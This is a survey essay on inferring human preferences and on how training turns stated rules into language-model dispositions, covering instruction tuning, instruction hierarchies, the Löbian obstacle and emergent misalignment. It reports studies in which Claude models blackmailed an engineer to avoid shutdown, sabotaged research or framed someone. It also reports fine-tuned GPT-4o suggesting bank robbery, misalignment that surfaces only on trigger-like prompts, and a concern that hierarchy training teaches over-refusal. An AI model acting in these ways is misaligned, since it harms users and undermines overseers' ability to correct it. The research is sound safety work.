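A helpful system would give the first Clara more cake and keep cake away from the second. It could do anything with the third, since she doesn't care. Offering Clara other foods won't show which of the three she is. If she turns down celery, she may be rational and not want it, anti-rational and want it, or indifferent and simply turn it down. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some possible planner ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless.

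If the system has no idea which explanation is correct, it can't play safe either. Suppose a whole cake is worth 1 to Clara and no cake is worth −1 if she likes cake, and these values are reversed if she hates it. If the system guesses wrong, she ends up 2 worse off than she could have been, the greatest possible loss. Giving her half a cake, worth 0 in either case, makes her certain to lose 1. An earlier theorem, which Armstrong and Mindermann adapt, shows that no policy can guarantee that the loss will be less than half of the greatest possible loss.

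When several theories fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a complete description of the explanation. On this measure, the Clara who hates cake is about as simple as the Clara who likes it, because a programmer can turn one into the other just by putting a minus sign in front of the values and another in front of the planner.

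The Clara who wants nothing may be simpler than either, because describing her takes little more than a list of what she does. Any other explanation must contain enough information to work out what she does, so it can't be much shorter. A realistic explanation would probably be much longer, because it would have to specify her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of Clara would have to say how much such things influence her, and so how far her choices depart from what she wants.

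These results depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the realistic explanation was a single character long, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claims to languages that nobody has rigged like this. They also only conjecture that realistic explanations are longer. But the result about minus signs doesn't need that conjecture, and it is damaging by itself, since a system that gets the sign wrong will do the opposite of what Clara wants.

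In this respect the problem is worse than Kripke's. Quus is more complicated than plus, so somebody who shares Lewis's preference for natural rules can reject it. That preference doesn't rule out the anti-rational Clara, because she is as regular as the rational one, with no odd exception at 57 or at 10,000 files.

One might object that Clara couldn't exist. On Finlay's account, part of wanting something is having some motivation to get it, so nobody could consistently pursue what she hates and avoid everything she likes. If he is right, the second and third explanations aren't about wanting. This seems a good reason to reject them, but it comes from a view about what wanting is, not from watching Clara. Finlay's account also doesn't settle more ordinary cases. Someone who buys cigarettes every morning and says every evening that he wants to stop has some motivation in each direction, and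 the account doesn't settle whether a system should help him stop or buy him cigarettes.

Asking Clara does not help either, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret. If she says "I love cake", the rational Clara is telling the truth, the anti-rational Clara says it because she would hate to say it, and the third just says it. Nobody would take the last two explanations seriously in conversation, but that is because people already make assumptions about why others say things.

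Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that humans must share many of these assumptions, because people regularly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. The agreement isn't complete, and they cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They are still fairly hopeful that a few modest assumptions and plenty of data would let a system work out the rest.

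An engineer could give the system one of these assumptions as a written instruction, such as "People usually choose what they like." The system would then have to work out what the engineer wanted from the fact that he typed this sentence. If it assumed that he always types the opposite of what he wants, the sentence would not correct that assumption.

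## Language models and statements that become dispositions (2022–2026)

An engineer who types "People usually choose what they like" into a system's instructions depends on the system to interpret the sentence correctly. Developers of language models can also train the model on the sentence. Training changes the model itself, so the effects can last when the sentence is no longer present.

A prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it. Suppose a developer puts "When in doubt, archive" at the top of the prompt for a model that manages the office's shared drive. The model receives that sentence along with the manager's request, and the sentence stops affecting the model once the developer deletes it from the prompt. If the model is instead trained on the sentence, it predicts the sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each prediction, the training procedure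 slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. These adjustments remain even if the developer later deletes the sentence.

This procedure directly makes the model more likely to produce the words "When in doubt, archive". It does not interpret the sentence, and producing the words is not the same as archiving anything. If the model does start to archive files, training has given it a rule, which it need not have adopted by accepting and following a statement of it.

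In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to reproduce a long document about its own values that was not in its prompt. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell of Anthropic quickly confirmed that the company had used the document in training. In January 2026 Anthropic published the full constitution, which is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the prompt it had published for Opus 4.5.

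### Continuing an instruction and obeying it

A base model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, has learned only to continue text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares GPT-3 with models that the company had trained further to do what users asked. In OpenAI's example, when prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution.

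Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was predicting how the prompt would continue if it were "text on a random webpage". A page that contains one such request may well be a list of them, so more requests are a sensible continuation. Adding "Please carry out this request" would add one more line to the text the model was continuing.

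A user can still get answers from a base model by prompting it. If a prompt contains several requests, each followed by a good answer, and ends with a new request, the most likely continuation is another answer. The user gets what she wants by giving the model a pattern it tends to continue, rather than by persuading it to obey.

Training can remove the need for this arrangement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors:

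1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked alternative responses to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model to predict which response a contractor would prefer.
3. The researchers trained the first model on another 31,000 prompts, rewarding responses that the second model scored highly. Training by reward in this way is called reinforcement learning.

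The contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of requests and answers. The contractors even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in languages other than English and some about computer code, although its new training data contained very little of either.

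GPT-3 acquired this disposition by learning from the contractors' work, not from a sentence telling it to follow instructions. OpenAI's researchers wrote instructions for the contractors, who could already read and follow them, and the contractors applied them to one case at a time. The contractors also had to make up many of the first prompts, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions. Their role resembles that of the coach who taught Harry to make inferences about talking animals.

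### How little training it takes

OpenAI said that this training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of GPT-3's original training, and that it mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of such training is necessary. Instruction tuning normally raises p(response | instruction), the probability of a good response given its instruction. They left the instructions blank and trained base models on 1,030 responses alone, so a model might be trained on a recipe, for example, without the request for it.

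They also trained models on single tasks, such as writing poems from titles. Finally, they left one base model's weights alone and adjusted its output with three hand-written rules. These rules made the model increasingly likely to stop as its response got longer, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words, such as "I" and "should", by fixed amounts. Another language model then compared the responses with those of a model that had received ordinary instruction tuning. A score of 50% would mean that the two were equally good. These are the results for the base model Llama-2-7B:

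| What the researchers added | How often its responses won |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% |
| Training on responses without instructions | 43.3% |
| Training on maths problems | 23.7% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% |
| The three rules, with no training | 24.4% |

The poetry data fits the rule "write a poem, whatever the request" as well as it fits "do what the request says". A model trained on it could have gone on like Wittgenstein's pupil and answered every question in verse. But these models wrote recipes and biographies when asked, and kept to the style of their training data only when the request resembled that data. Since the examples fit both rules, what the models had learned earlier from ordinary text mostly determined how they went on. Training on chess games did not help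 models follow requests at all, so not every kind of extra training has this effect.

Hewitt and colleagues explain the results with a test of the base models. They gave a model an instruction and compared the probability it assigned to the proper response with the probability it assigned to a good response to a different instruction. Llama-2-7B gave the proper response the higher probability 80.4% of the time before instruction tuning and 77.4% of the time after it. For example, after a request for a soup recipe, a base model might give a particular recipe a probability of one in a million, a particular biography one in a billion, and another request one in a thousand. It favours the right answer over the wrong one, but it will probably write another request. Training only has to make answers of every kind more likely for the right answer to become the most likely output.

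So the base model already had much of what it needed to interpret instructions but lacked a disposition to act on them. This is evidence only about coarse interpretation, because a model can tell a soup recipe from a biography by matching the topic to the request. The test does not show that a base model would read "clear out the old files" as the manager meant it. Llama-2's developers might also have included instructions and responses in its original training. But the developers of a second model, OLMo-7B, had not deliberately done so, and training on responses alone still raised its score from 4.7% to 43.7%.

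### Descriptions without examples

All of this training used examples of good behaviour. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model would act on a description it had seen only in training. They made up seven chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, and Aardvark, which answers with a country's international calling code. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots without any examples of their answers. Then they gave it a question and the name of the chatbot that was supposed to answer. The prompt might name Pangolin and ask about the weather, without mentioning German.

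GPT-3 trained on 300 copies of each description did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. "Taken out of context: On measuring situational awareness in LLMs" attributes this difference to noise in the scoring. Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised the score to 17%. Adding examples for other chatbots helped only when the paraphrases were also included. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two documents, and the best model scored 9%.

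Even small models learned to recite the descriptions almost perfectly, but larger models were better at acting on them. The small models resemble Ryle's stupid chess player, who knows every maxim by heart and still plays badly. Their results show that training can make a sentence more probable without producing the behaviour it describes. The paraphrases may have helped by connecting Pangolin and German in more of the ways that could matter when the model had to answer a question. GPT-3 was a base model, and later models may do much better.

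In another experiment, the researchers gave a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, a reward of up to 1 for a cheerful film review and a bonus of 10 for writing in German. The prompt was in English and named Pangolin. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, a model trained on text about Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time. A model not trained on that text never learned to get the bonus. The first model then tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The text about Pangolin had led it to write in German, but the rewards extended that behaviour well beyond Pangolin.

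Training can also turn a disposition into a statement. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that some models trained only on risky choices described themselves as risky when asked.

### Documents about a model's character

Developers now use descriptions like these to shape the models they release. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on a known fault. In fictional tests, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in these ways in 22% of tests. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI had a similar opportunity to misbehave and did not take it, which lowered the rate only to 15%.

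Then they changed how they produced the transcripts:

1. They added a passage to the prompt describing the AI as, among other things, "deeply opposed to deception".
2. The model read this passage and wrote its response.
3. They deleted the passage from the transcript.
4. They trained the model on what was left.

The best passage tested brought the rate down to about 3%. After training, the model behaved more as if it were reading the passage, even though it was no longer shown it. This is the clearest case of a statement becoming a disposition. The training worked because the model could already read the statement well enough to write a good response. A base model that continued the passage with more passages like it would have produced useless transcripts.

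The researchers also tried a passage that begins "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals". The model behaved worse when the passage was in its prompt. But leaving the passage in the training transcripts, followed by well-behaved responses, reduced bad behaviour further. Training had to change the model more to get a good response after a prompt like that, and the change remained when the prompt was gone. A passage's meaning to a reader is therefore a poor guide to the effect of training on it, unless one also knows what comes after it.

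Training on explanations also helped. In another dataset, users faced ethical dilemmas and the model advised them. Training on it reduced the model's own bad behaviour about as much as training on a dataset of temptations that was 28 times larger. Most of the benefit came from a step in which Claude reread each response alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote it to fit. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 times higher. Training on both documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which dealt with the blackmail test, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

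Smaller projects work in a similar way. *Open Character Training* (2025) starts from hand-written constitutions for 11 different characters, uses them to generate preferences between pairs of responses, and then trains each model on material in which it reflects on its character. It uses three models that had already learned to follow instructions.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, are more doubtful about what descriptions can do. They had models choose a ship for each trading voyage, either by the rules of a charter or for the most profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air first on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model that had read about profit-seeking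 dispatchers, and then received the same examples, chose profit 92% of the time. Wittgenstein's pupil could not have worked out from his examples which rule his teacher meant. The examples in this experiment also fitted two rules, but the documents determined which one the model learned.

But the effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recite the charter, and it said it preferred following rules to making a profit. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a different model quoted phrases from the charter in its reasoning and then chose profit anyway. Both models could reproduce text from the charter but lacked a reliable disposition to act on it.

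Baines and colleagues also trained models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules, so that only the documents covered the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. The benefit shrank when the researchers took the examples of those two rules that appeared in some of the documents and replaced them with general descriptions.

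These results conflict with Anthropic's less than they seem to, because Anthropic's later training rewarded much the same behaviour as its documents described, whereas the 164 examples rewarded the opposite. Baines and colleagues agree that documents help when later training supports them, and note that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies. Documents seem to be effective at shaping behaviour that the examples leave open, but not at changing behaviour when the examples contradict them.

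### Which instruction comes first

Models that follow instructions need a way to handle conflicting ones. A company that builds a product on a language model usually puts its own instructions in a system message, before anything the user types. It wants those instructions to prevail, and the simplest way to arrange this would be to tell the model so.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether that works. They combined 100 ordinary tasks with six pairs of incompatible demands. The system message might ask for at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. In one condition, they added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message. The table shows how often each model met the system message's demand, and how often it met a demand when no other demand conflicted with it.

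| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

The sentence helped every model, but even the best one failed to follow the system message more than a third of the time. With longer and more realistic prompts, the sentence raised GPT-4o's score only from 35.8% to 40.7%. Some models also mentioned the conflict without resolving it correctly. Llama-70B mentioned it in about a fifth of its responses, but followed the system message in only 31% of those.

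This test of stating a priority is not entirely fair, because the added sentence doesn't mention users or say what to do when instructions conflict. A model with no tendency to rank its instructions would treat the sentence as just another firm demand. Still, a fuller statement would also be part of the prompt, and the model would need some disposition to follow it when choosing between the other instructions.

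Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, found a similar pattern in 13 models. When instructions conflicted, GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9% to 70.0%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 92.3% to 14.0%. Since the two models scored about the same without conflicting instructions, Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o handled the conflicts better because OpenAI had trained it to rank instructions.

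Later experiments support that explanation. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used reinforcement learning on conflicting instructions to raise the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. They warn that such training may teach a model to refuse too much. A model that refuses whenever a user seems suspicious would earn many rewards without learning the rule the trainers intended.

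*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to put the system message ahead of users' requests when the two conflict. The researchers used Claude to rewrite half of the requests so that they conflicted with the system message, and rewarded the model for working out which to follow. A developer can then write new rules in the system message and rely on the model's trained tendency to put them first.

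### What a prompt adds to a trained model

Stated rules can greatly help a model that is able to use them. In *Beyond Instruction Following*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models rules of inference in their prompts, such as "if person A likes person B, then person B likes person A". To use this rule, a model has to apply it to particular people, as Fiore's Carrie could and Kripke's Harry could not. Most models did better on most tasks with the relevant rule than without it, but did less well when the prompt also contained 30 irrelevant rules.

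They also changed some rules to give false conclusions. GPT-4o answered 81% of questions about family relationships correctly when given the true rule, but gave the answer the altered rule required only 38% of the time. It seems to have relied partly on what it already knew about families. A model often follows an established disposition instead of a stated rule that conflicts with it.

The wording of a rule determines how much it leaves to the model. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes both vague and explicit statements of priority. One vague instruction, "Respect the instruction hierarchy", is useful only to a model that has already learned the hierarchy. An explicit one puts system instructions before a developer's and a developer's before a user's. A model that can follow rankings could use this instruction without having learned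 the hierarchy beforehand, but it would still have to recognise when two instructions conflict.

### Principles about how to read principles

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written documents about how their models should behave, and each gives some guidance on how to read instructions or the document itself. In the preface to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues call it a "detailed description of Anthropic's intentions" for Claude's values and behaviour. A reader who takes this seriously will treat an awkward sentence as a poor description of an intention and try to work out what Anthropic intended. Someone reading a list of regulations might feel bound by the sentence as written.

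The 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which Geng and colleagues quote, contains a simple ranking under which a developer's message "should take precedence" over a user's if the two conflict. Under the 2025 versions, the model should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. One can read this as treating the wording as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of what a person wants.

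Each of these is a stated rule for reading other statements, like the manager's "do what I mean by that". Neither could teach a system to read, because the system has to read the rule first. But a language model can read in many ways. It has learned from stories in which a genie grants the exact words of a wish, and from others in which a friend sees what someone is really asking for. A rule specifying which kind of reader to be can therefore give the model new information. Suppose the model treats "clear out the old files" as evidence of what the manager values, and knows that she values contracts still in force. It then has a reason to keep the seven-year-old contract, which it wouldn't have if it were matching files against the word "old".

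OpenAI's rule leaves the model to judge what the manager intends and when her wording is a poor guide to it. A model that took what people intend to be whatever would please them at the time could apply the rule conscientiously and still tell her only what she wanted to hear.

Designers must also choose how far a system should look past an instruction. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence, proposes that a system should learn what people mean by their words and do that, without pursuing whatever it thinks they want deep down. Its example is an employee who is sure the boss would love a holiday but does not clear the boss's diary without asking. OpenAI's rule need not tell a model to clear the diary either, since the intent behind an instruction does not include everything its author would like. A system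 built to serve people's deeper wishes would sometimes have a reason to depart from their instructions that an instruction-following system would lack.

Unlike the manager's clause, these documents can be used in training as well as in a prompt. Anthropic says that its constitution is crucial to training and "directly shapes Claude's behavior". When Claude rewrote training responses to fit the constitution, its reading of each passage became part of the data for the next model. Both good and bad readings could become habits this way. If Claude misunderstood a passage, a later model might learn to act on the misunderstanding while the passage stayed the same, just as the source of Thompson's compiler would look the same if the programmer had misread the chart.

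### Cases the principles leave open

A set of principles may not settle a case, even for a capable reader. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm. A passenger mentioned a deadly epidemic and a lockdown. When a couple who seemed unaware of it asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm than good, but the first law does not settle which decision was right.

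Such cases are common in training data. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on a study by Buyl and colleagues in which people and models judged which of two responses better fits a set of principles. Buyl and colleagues distinguish consensus, where all the relevant principles favour the same response; conflict, where they favour different ones; and indifference, where none decides the matter. A large share of the data falls under conflict or indifference, where the judge has to use discretion. Judges also prioritised different principles, and they sometimes disagreed even when all the relevant principles favoured the same response.

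The label from such a judgement records only which response won. If a judge repeatedly prefers a helpful response to a cautious one, the model learns to put helpfulness first, whether or not the written principles rank the two. Razeghi concludes that applying principles always involves interpretation, which is close to what Kant said about judgement. He adds that when a request is unclear, a model may ask a question, refuse, or go ahead on its best guess, and that this choice is itself an interpretation. A test that has the model compare two ready-made answers cannot show how often it would have asked a question.

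He et al. measured how much the interpretation of a rule depends on which model reads it. They took 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and had five open models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. All five tended to read rules broadly, but how broadly depended on the model and the rule. The models had different dispositions in how they interpreted rules, and a developer who used one of them to produce training data would pass its dispositions on to the model being trained.

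The researchers then added stated guidance modelled on lawyers' canons of interpretation, such as an instruction to read rules narrowly. The guidance generally increased agreement among the judges on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Many kinds of guidance helped with a rule about making few assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with one about wanting only humanity's benefit. These results fit Hart's view that canons can reduce uncertainty without removing it. They also show that a rule for reading rules can help models that already read well, since all five judges could understand the guidance and change their verdicts accordingly.

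Rewriting the rules worked even better. The researchers had a single model apply each rule under twelve kinds of guidance, and measured disagreement from 0, when all twelve verdicts match, to 1, when they split evenly. One rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Changing this to "not promote or condone" them reduced average disagreement from 0.265 to 0.027.

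The revision substantially changes the rule's meaning, though most of the people who checked it did not think so. A soup recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so it is unclear whether it complies with the original rule, but it obviously complies with the revised one. He and his colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts need not match what a rule's author intended. If a developer wanted its model to speak up against torture, the revised rule would get the judges to agree by dropping that requirement.

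## What keeps an interpretive disposition in place (2008–2026)

Suppose a developer has trained a model that takes instructions as people mean them. The developer will probably keep training it, a company may train its own copy on office records, and the model may help write the program that replaces it. Any of these could change how the system on the shared drive interprets the manager's requests. Protection against such changes might come from a mathematical proof, the system's own approval of how it interprets requests, more training, or people who correct it.

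### Proving that a successor is safe

A system that can rewrite its own program, or write a new one, determines how its successor will behave. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve successors much like themselves, so that one design repeats across generations like tiles across a floor.

Their agents act on proofs. Let T be a mathematical theory such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. "T proves φ" means that there is a proof of the statement φ from those axioms. An agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it is now considering a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one at a time, because it would have to do all the successor's thinking in advance. So it has to argue in general terms:

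1. If the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The agent must prove all this in T. Line 1 only describes the successor's program. Line 2 has the form "if T proves φ, then φ". The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 which implies that T proves a statement of this form only when T proves φ itself. To establish line 2 for every action the successor might consider, the agent would therefore need to prove that each of those actions is safe, including wiping the shared drive.

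Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "not φ" to the axioms of T, and call the result T′.
3. In T′, "not φ" and the statement in line 1 together yield "T does not prove φ".
4. If T does not prove φ, then adding "not φ" to T creates no contradiction. So T′ proves that T′ is consistent.
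5. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must then be inconsistent.
6. Since adding "not φ" to T creates a contradiction, T proves φ.

This difficulty is the Löbian obstacle. An agent can get past it by starting with a stronger theory than its successor's:

| Theory the agent uses | Its axioms | Successors the agent can approve |
|---|---|---|
| T₂ | T₁, plus "if T₁ proves φ, then φ" for every φ | those that act on proofs in T₁ |
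| T₁ | T₀, plus "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ | those that act on proofs in T₀ |
| T₀ | Peano arithmetic | none that act on proofs in T₀ |

An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a hundred generations of successors, but each must trust a weaker theory than its parent did, and the last can't approve another like itself.

In this series, as in Carroll's, a statement that justifies one step leaves another unjustified. But Achilles' list of premises grows for ever, while the agents' theories get weaker until they reach T₀. His added premises are also unnecessary, because Z already follows from A and B, whereas T₁ is stronger than T₀ and can prove that T₀ is consistent. The agent is almost the opposite of the Tortoise, who accepts the general statement but never takes the step. It always takes the step, because it acts on whatever it proves safe, but it can't prove the general statement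 that what it proves is true.

The obstacle remains for agents with limited memory and time, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for such agents. A forum post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, instead weakens the condition a successor must meet. A program X approves a successor Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X passes this test itself, because nothing can lose in fewer steps than itself. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic can then show, one step at a time, that neither program ever loses, and X never has to prove that this trust is justified.

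Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with agents that follow updateless decision theory, which do what they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they were in. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. The paper proves that such an agent never strictly prefers a plan in which it modifies itself, as long as its results depend only on what it does and not on, say, its programming language. This is because a plan without self-modification could include whatever the modified agent would do. But this agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later one.

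A more realistic version decides each situation separately, and it can fall into traps. Suppose an agent must choose twice between a red and a green button, with its memory wiped in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red on the other occasion, red looks better, and it may end up with only $5. An agent like this has a reason to change itself. Demski and colleagues first exclude such traps by assumption, and concede that the agent's trust in its own decisions then rests on something "bold and unjustifiable". They then try narrower assumptions, and describe all their theorems as sketches.

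These results apply only if somebody can state the property worth preserving. Nobody has a formula for taking "clear out the old files" as the manager means it, and language models do not choose their actions by proving theorems. Provable stability would also preserve a bad disposition as firmly as a good one. An agent with no reason to modify itself can still change when somebody else trains it.

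### A mind's verdict on itself

A system that can't prove its reasoning sound might still examine that reasoning and approve of it. The approval should not take the form of a proof, because by Löb's theorem, a theory T that proved "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ would prove every statement, including false ones.

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky asks where such an examination could end. He expects the Sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen on thousands of days. He expects the future to resemble the past because he prefers the simplest theory that fits the facts, a principle known as Occam's razor. And he trusts Occam's razor because it has worked before, which brings him back to the past. He accepts this loop but leaves everything in it open to question. He keeps examining his principles with the only mind he has and changes any that fail. He doubts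 that anyone could start from nothing and justify reasoning, because a listener who did not already use modus ponens "might be out of luck".

To show that not every circular justification is acceptable, Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper with two statements on it: that everything on the sheet is true, and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Someone who believes the sheet cannot explain how it could have come to match real atoms. Trust in Occam's razor can be explained this way, because natural selection would have eliminated brains that were hopeless at prediction. Carroll would also have recognised that Yudkowsky uses a rule to test the statement that the rule works, whereas the sheet's only support is a statement written on it.

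A bad rule can seem good when it is judged by that same rule. Yudkowsky describes minds that think something becomes less likely the more often it has happened. When asked why they keep a way of predicting that always fails, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!", which is an excellent reason by their standards. In his milder example, the first nine balls drawn from an urn are three red and six white. The chance that the next is red is 4/11 for someone who thinks the urn's maker picked the proportion of red at random, and 7/11 for someone who thinks the urn began with ten of each. Thinking harder about those nine balls won't make the two people agree, because each is reasoning correctly from what they assumed about the urn.

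Yudkowsky sees the difficulty and asks whether most minds would be wrong if they were generated at random and left to become consistent. He answers that evolution did not generate human minds at random. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on the process that produced a mind rather than on the mind's approval of itself.

Self-examination can still catch mistakes that leave some of a mind's abilities intact. Yudkowsky's example is people who lose their religion after noticing, while still believing, that nobody answers their prayers. Similarly, a system that misreads "old" but correctly understands the message "Where has my contract gone?" can discover its mistake. But if it takes the message as a routine request for the file's location, it will report that it deleted the contract and go on as before.

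### Narrow training, broad effects

A language model's mind comes mostly from training. Training can give the model a disposition to read instructions well, but it can also change behaviour that the trainers didn't mean to change. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after training on answers containing insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment.

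Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each subject. When a user needed money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect, but rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers did, even though a reward contains far less information than a written example. The rate of misalignment varies widely with the model and the data. Wang and colleagues cite another team's 14-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time but was almost always coherent. When they mixed good and bad data themselves, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for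 code it appeared only once three-quarters of the examples were insecure.

In most of these answers, the model interpreted the request correctly. The model that proposed a bank robbery, for example, was responding to a user who wanted money with a way to get it. Training had changed how the model acted on the request, so the experiments bear more directly on executive dispositions than on interpretive ones. They still matter for both, because they show that training on one task can alter how a model responds to quite different requests.

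Wang and colleagues also found that a little further training seemed to reverse the misalignment. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, the misaligned GPT-4o gave bad answers only 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%. Later experiments make these results less reassuring. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they had matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and they could misalign the model a second time.

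A fix can also hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models with ordinary questions and then with versions that resembled the harmful part of the models' training. They might ask models trained on insecure code to answer inside a Python template. For a model trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip".

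| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes | 0% | 8.7% (the fishing trip) |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless conversations | near 0% | 0.41% |
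| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The long training on harmless conversation worked best, reducing the rate of misbehavior almost to zero. Mixing harmless data in with the insecure code was much less effective than the model's answers to ordinary questions suggested. A developer who tested with only ordinary questions would have approved a model that misbehaved in more than a fifth of its answers when the request looked like a programming exercise.

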